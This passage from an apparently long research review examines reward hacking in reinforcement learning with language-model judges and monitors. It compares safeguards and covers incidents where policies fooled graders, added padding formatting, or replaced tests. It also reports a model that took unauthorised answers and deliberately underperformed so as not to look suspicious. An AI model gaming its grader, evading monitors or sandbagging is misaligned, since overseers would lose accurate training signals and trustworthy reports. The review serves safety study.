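| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| None | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on cases where an ensemble disagrees | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
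| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's responses helped more than retraining on cases where the members of an ensemble disagreed. Beigi and colleagues suggest this is because reward models trained on similar data make many of the same mistakes. Using the Auditor as a gate worked better than either kind of retraining and preserved nearly all the gain in helpfulness.

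The policy still gamed its tests almost five times as often as before training. The Auditor can also miss a strategy that the Hacker never tried, because the Auditor stops learning before the new policy starts. This version reads the activations of a scalar reward model just before the model outputs its score. In a reasoning reward model, the corresponding activations depend on the rationale the model has just written. If the policy has misled the model into writing a mistaken rationale, the activations may look the same as they would for a good response, though nobody has tested this.

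### Evidence that the policy cannot write

A reference answer greatly improves a reward model's accuracy. Hong and colleagues tested general reward models without reference answers on a balanced set of right and wrong mathematical solutions. These models scored between 47% and 53%, about the same as guessing. The model that Hong and colleagues trained to use a reference answer scored 89.4%.

Yet this same model caused the collapse when they kept it fixed. The judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments also had the correct answer, and policies still exploited several of them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that received the problem, the true answer and the policy's response. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, because the policy had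 learned to add meaningless formatting. Limiting the policy's updates, either with a KL penalty or by discouraging changes that the reward is very sensitive to, prevented the worst of this exploitation.

A judge given a reference answer must still read the policy's text to decide whether the two match, and that text can mislead it. Showing the judge less of the text helps only if the part it sees is harmless. Lyu and colleagues passed on only the final answer when the response marked one, and otherwise the last 1,000 characters. None of the patterns they studied marked a final answer, so they all reached the judge under the 1,000-character rule. Automatically rejecting responses without a marked answer would have blocked these patterns as written.

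It is safer to give the judge a narrow task and let a program produce the verdict, as ReVeR does for hard rules and Arunkumar and colleagues did with their language-model judge. The policy can still produce text that the judge misreads, but that text can't persuade the judge to give a higher score.

Zhou's "de-anchored" reward is instead designed to keep the proposed answer from influencing the judge's verdict. A judge that reads a proposed answer tends to assess whether it is plausible, and neither telling the judge to recompute the answer nor using a stronger judge fixed this. The de-anchored reward kept the false-positive rate at zero throughout training. The judge's own ability limits such a reward, because a judge that can't solve a problem can't recognise the right answer to it. The method also suits problems with a single answer much better than essays, where any verdict has to depend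 on what the policy wrote.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

A monitor separate from the system that provides the reward can look for signs of exploitation. When the monitor flags an attempt, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward or leave the attempt out of the update (screening).

*Steering RL Training* compares the two in a programming task with a deliberate loophole that lets the policy replace the tests used to grade it. Qwen3-4B found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps and then exploited it in 79% of its responses. The monitors were an exact check, versions of that check with random errors, a probe of the policy's activations, and a language-model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5). Each combination had three runs.

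With the exact check, penalties reduced hacking to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both policies were better at programming than one trained without the loophole. With the probe, none of the penalty runs ended in hacking, but one of the screening runs did. The judge was right only about half the time during training, although it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that screened with it ended in hacking. Its many false alarms slowed learning of the programming task under both methods.

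Penalties protect better than screening because they make hacking less likely, while screening only stops it from being reinforced. Screening also reduces the number of attempts in each update, which gives more influence to any hack the monitor misses. But a penalty does more harm when the monitor wrongly flags good work, because training then discourages that work instead of ignoring it. At the same monitor accuracy, screened policies solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than penalized policies.

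*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses the policy's internal activations to estimate how much an attempt relies on a shortcut, then reduces the attempt's advantage accordingly.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the programming experiment with ten runs per condition and up to 400 steps. The results were less encouraging, as most runs ended in hacking despite a penalty from a probe or a 235-billion-parameter judge. Wong and colleagues reported in November 2026 that policies can learn to escape such monitors.

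Their reward scheme shows why even a good monitor may not be enough. Passing the tests earns 3 points, code that runs earns 0.5, and a flagged attempt loses 3. If a monitor makes random errors 10% of the time, a hack earns on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $0.5 + 3s$ on average, less 0.3 for false alarms. At a success rate of 35%, that is 1.25, which is more reward than hacking earns, but below 20% hacking earns more. This fits the reported finding that hacking is less common on easier problems. Without a monitor, all the runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set.

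Monitors with random errors protected as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, which fits the difference between random and systematic error. The judges' accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well the policy would perform afterward. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed set, but the policy solved 19.4% of problems after training with the most capable one, GLM 5.1, and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. By the end of training, having the judge reason before its verdict had made Qwen3 235B more accurate and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

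Wong and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking. The strongest setting, in which penalties were proportional to the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for correct code, caused 40% of runs to degenerate into almost entirely wrong answers. Screening had some advantages over penalties when the monitor was a probe, but none when it was a judge.

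The next experiment applied the earlier findings to a task closer to essay writing. The policy wrote short biographies and earned reward for detail, accuracy and overall quality, with a language model grading the quality. Without a monitor, it learned to invent facts. A basic judge penalty did not help, but a stronger judge with a lower threshold for flagging, combined with easier prompts, reduced the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points. An improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points.

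### What the safeguards require

The table shows what each safeguard needs and whether anyone has tested it in training with a reward model or monitor that reasons before giving its verdict.

| Safeguard | Ground truth | Stronger model | Tested with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in *ReCode* | An exact check for every task | Not needed | No, scalar reward model |
| Average of reward models | Not needed | Not needed | No, scalar reward models |
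| Trusted anchor | One reward without a shortcut | Not needed | No, programs only |
| Updated reward model in *Cooper* | An exact check to label new examples | Not needed | No, scalar reward model |
| Auditor | Checks on its examples of good responses | Not needed | No, scalar reward model |
| Reference answer | A correct answer for every task | Not needed | Yes, and policies exploited some of the judges |
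| Penalty or screening | Not needed, but gave the best results | Helps when the monitor is a judge | Yes, in the monitor but not in the reward |

Most of the safeguards with the strongest evidence need an exact check or a known answer. A developer who has one may not need a reasoning reward model to judge whether the task was done. The reward model is then most useful for ranking attempts that have already passed, which are also the attempts for which a gate lets its score count.

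For essays and advice, the remaining options are ensembles and monitors. Ensembles are limited because their members share mistakes. A monitor might do better if it checked for something narrower than the reward model does, such as whether the response attempts the task at all. Wong and colleagues' biography experiment suggests that a capable judge can do this when it is told what kind of fault to look for. But rules aimed at the Llama policy's strategy did not help the reference judge in the Meta and Yale study, and nobody has yet tested a separate monitor in a training run of that kind.

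## Reports from large training programmes and accidental failures

Several large developers now train on rewards from models that reason in writing, at a larger scale than academic experiments. In their technical reports, they explain what they use these rewards for, but rarely include the comparisons needed to tell whether the reasoning helped. A reported failure shows that such failures happen in practice, but because developers choose what to publish, the number of reports is a poor guide to how common they are.

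### What developers use the rewards for

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data, but often document this only partly. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play, for example, include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues, which no program can check.

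As early as December 2024, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge its own answers to open-ended questions, taking a vote over several judgements. The voting raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%, cutting its errors by a fifth.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek has replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model, which scores the policy's trajectories on tasks that come with rubrics. It still uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check. The same network serves as both policy and reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles.

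DeepSeek says that this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human annotations, but it gives no figures for either claim in its account of the method. The finished model's benchmark results can't confirm or refute the claims, because much else in the training changed too. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialists, then trained the final model to match their token probabilities on its own outputs. In that last stage, the model no longer optimises a judge's score, but it could still inherit anything a specialist had learned by exploiting its judge, because it copies the specialist's behaviour whatever the cause.

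Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, ties its judge more closely to exact checks. *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced a self-critique reward, in which the model compares its own answers to open-ended requests using written rubrics. Moonshot keeps updating the judge with results from tasks that have exact checks, hoping that what it learns carries over to tasks without them.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends generative reward models to agents that write code, search the web or produce finished documents and designs. These reward models supplement a verified reward, and grade qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal rather than just accepting or rejecting an attempt. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder, but does not report how well this works.

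Moonshot doesn't say how it combines the two rewards, and the risk depends on this. If it adds them, training could reinforce a failed attempt for its polish, as happened in the *ReCode* experiments. Kimi K2.5's method limits this because it subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a low weight on the reward model keeps its influence low. In the earlier example, all eight attempts fail, and the reward model gives one of them 0.6 and the others 0.2. With a weight of 0.3, the best attempt's advantage would be about 0.1, compared with 2.6 with the division.

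Moonshot phases out some other rewards that a policy could exploit. Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator that hands out work to several sub-agents, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for this as

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

where the terms reward success at the task, working in parallel, and sub-agents that finish their work. Moonshot lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so the policy can't keep profiting from sub-agents it doesn't need. Developers could treat a reasoning reward model in the same way, using it while few attempts succeed and withdrawing it before the policy has had time to find its flaws. This requires an exact check that can take over. Moonshot has also published too little detail for others to reproduce its results.

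*Kimi K3* (July 2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks.

### Training with and without a grader

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) is unusually detailed and includes a comparison with the grader switched off. The company spent about $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, and grading took 12.7% of the computation. That share is much smaller than in the Meta and Yale study, which used as many processors to run the judge as to train the policy.

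Xiaomi grades agents with programs where it can. In its security tasks, an agent has to trigger a particular known bug. Xiaomi rejected language-model judges for these tasks because they gave different verdicts on the same attempt. It instead compared the type and location of the crash with those expected from the bug. In office tasks, programs check facts such as database values, and a language model grades the more open-ended parts.

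Coding tasks make up 68% of the training and come with tests, so the grader's main job there is to tell good solutions from poor ones that also pass. Xiaomi does this in two ways. For some of the tasks that the policy usually solves, an agent studies several attempts in advance and writes rubrics for the solution and for the way of working. During training, a grader inspects each attempt in its own environment and scores it on both. The reward is

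$$R = R_{\text{test}} \times S_{\text{solution}} \times S_{\text{behaviour}}$$

A failed attempt gets a reward of 0. A passing attempt with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72, and one with scores of 0.5 and 0.8 gets 0.40. If the group contained only these two passing attempts, training would make the one with the lower reward less likely, even though its code works.

For the remaining coding tasks, the grader compares all the attempts in a group and redistributes the credit among those that passed. Each passing attempt $i$ starts with an advantage $A_i$, its reward minus the group's average, and the grader's ranking gives it a quality factor $f_i$ of at most 1. Its new advantage is

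$$A'_i = \lambda f_i A_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j f_j A_j}$$

where the sums run over the passing attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, so that each has an advantage of 0.5. If two get a factor of 1 and two get 0.5, their advantages become 0.67 and 0.33, while those of the failed attempts stay at −0.5. The total credit is unchanged, apart from a cap that Xiaomi puts on $\lambda$. A mistaken ranking can favour the wrong working solution, but it can't make a failed attempt look better than a passing one.

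The grader can overrule the tests only to lower a reward, which it sets to zero if it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked solution.

Xiaomi trained its smaller model on coding alone, once with this redistribution and once without. The pass rate on a software benchmark kept rising through step 52 with the redistribution but stopped improving steadily without it. In the run without it, attempts also grew rapidly longer and more of them hit the length limit. Audits found that policies trained without the grader more often suppressed errors, relaxed validation and changed settings just to pass tests, while those trained with it wrote smaller patches that stayed within the task.

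This is good evidence that a grader can improve training even when tests already supply the main reward. But the grader explicitly favoured small, careful changes, so it is less surprising that the audits found such changes. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from written reasoning, because the grader could read the code, run tests and detect leaked solutions.

Before its main runs, Xiaomi had a dedicated agent look for ways to cheat in the training environments. The agent found many that earlier training had not revealed. Xiaomi repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent found no more. Confirmed hacks then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. At 25,000 attempts per step, that could still mean up to 500 hacks per step, and the figure includes only hacks that Xiaomi detected. In the published examples, agents looked up existing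 fixes instead of writing their own. These hacks exploited the tests, so the figure doesn't show how often attempts received quality scores they didn't deserve.

### One model as policy and judge

The main argument for DeepSeek's approach is that models tend to judge work better as they become more capable. A policy that learns to write better proofs may also get better at finding gaps in them, whereas a fixed judge may fall behind the policy it grades. Wong and colleagues' experiments offer some support, since the most capable of four judges with similar test scores produced the best policy. Using one network as both policy and judge also means developers don't have to train and run a separate reward model, although the judge still has to write its rationales.

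The main argument against having a policy grade its own output is that it is likely to rate its own mistakes as correct. If the policy has learned the wrong date for a historical event, it will write that date and then approve it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of a policy's 100 answers are wrong, ten because of careless slips and ten because of false beliefs. As a judge, the same model catches nine of the slips but only one of the false beliefs, so it accepts half of the wrong answers. If training then eliminates the slips, the policy improves from 80 correct answers to 90, but the judge accepts nine of the ten wrong answers that remain, even though its judging hasn't changed. Self-judging could therefore work well at first and become less reliable later, and a test before training would not reveal this.

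A separate judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the policy, and judges from different developers share many mistakes. For its office tasks, Xiaomi uses a version of MiMo-V2.6 from before reinforcement learning as the grader. This grader doesn't change as the policy trains, but it starts with much the same mistakes. A fixed judge also gives the policy a stable target to exploit, as the collapse in *Cooper* showed.

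Training the judge can correct false beliefs only where the labels come from outside the model. DeepSeek gets these labels from a small set of human annotations, and Moonshot gets them from exact checks. It is uncertain whether the correction extends to other tasks. In *Generative Verifiers*, training on easy mathematics carried over to harder problems, but in *RM-OPD*, training on other subjects made a model worse at judging mathematics. A fair test of self-judging would have experts compare the results of training one policy with itself as judge and another with an equally capable separate model as judge. DeepSeek's account of its reward model contains no such comparison.

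### Two accidental failures

In two published cases, researchers who were not studying reward hacking found that a policy had learned to fool its judge.

In February 2026, *Gaia2* reported a failure in its verifier, which compares an agent's actions with reference actions. The verifier checks some details by exact comparison and uses a language model for free text. During training on search tasks, an agent overwhelmed the language model with increasingly complex code until it accepted wrong results. The problem did not return after a check on the style of the output was added. Because the verifier was built for a benchmark, the same weakness could also have inflated benchmark scores if nobody had trained against it first.

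*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes the other case. Su trained models to answer questions, solve mathematics problems and decline questions that have no answer, in 16 runs covering four starting models and four mixtures of tasks. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the correct one. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted around 5% of Qwen3-4B's answers on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training. The share then jumped to about 95%. The other 15 runs looked normal.

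The policy had learned to write longer responses with headings, bullet points and invented background sections. GPT-4o was more likely to mark these responses as correct, although the policy had not learned more facts. Su tested this on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions by searching each response for the correct answer, and by having two other models add formatting to the responses without changing their content.

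| Policy | Accepted by GPT-4o | Contains the correct answer | Accepted after GPT-4o reformatted it | Accepted after GPT-5 reformatted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of tasks | 4.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 22.0% |

The judge accepted about 47 of the HotpotQA-trained policy's 150 answers, and 85% of those 47 did not contain the correct answer. The 6.7% is a share of all 150 answers, although the summary at the top of Su's post presents it as a share of the accepted ones. The acceptance rate in this sample, about 31%, is much lower than the 95% in the training curve, and Su does not explain the difference. Both acceptance rates are far above the starting rate, but the share of answers containing the right facts did not rise.

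The reformatting test is less conclusive than it looks, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 store many more facts than a 4-billion-parameter model and either could have corrected an answer while reformatting it. Su does not report how many of the reformatted answers contained the correct answer. However, the policy's own answers show the exploit without this test.

Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings would not have helped, because the judge's errors were systematic. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five times, it accepted between 32% and 34% each time and gave at least 95% of the answers the same grade in all five runs.

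Reasoning might have helped, but we can't tell from this case because GPT-4o's replies were limited to ten tokens, which left no room for a rationale. A judge that first wrote down the policy's final answer and compared it with the correct one might have ignored the formatting. Su instead switched to a much shorter prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen reward hacking since.

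That is weak evidence for the new prompt, because the original one failed in only one run of 16. If each new run had the same one-in-16 chance of failing, Su would need about 46 clean runs in a row before the probability of such a streak fell to about 5%. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a slower, smaller exploit could look like ordinary progress. Su noticed the original failure because the score on an unfamiliar test jumped so suddenly. Accidents found this way are probably more dramatic than those that aren't.

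### Policies that model their grader

In both accidents, the policy could have found its exploit by trial and error, without knowing that a judge existed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training also teaches models to work out what their grader rewards and act on it, which they call reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers want, ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike.

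The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model breaks its promise more often when it believes the grader rewards doing so, it is putting the grader's preferences ahead of its developers'.

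They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents. Reading them made it more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and had little effect when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

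A second set of tests covered harmless matters of coding style, such as the choice of quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the models' preference between them changed little.

Højmark and colleagues cite related reports from Anthropic that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their work to it. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

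None of this shows that reasoning reward models cause reward-seeking. The paper does not compare types of reward, and the grader in the invented documents about honesty was for verifiable rewards. The o3 versions were also not the released model.

The results do matter for how a policy might come to exploit a reasoning reward model. Lyu and colleagues' forecasts depend on how often the starting policy produces a pattern that the judge accepts. A policy that has learned to think about its grader could write such text on purpose, even if it almost never appeared in earlier samples. Exploiting a grader may also make a policy more likely to think about graders. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to cheat on programming tests, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.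 If rewards from a flawed judge have the same effect, a policy that stumbles on one exploit could start looking for others.
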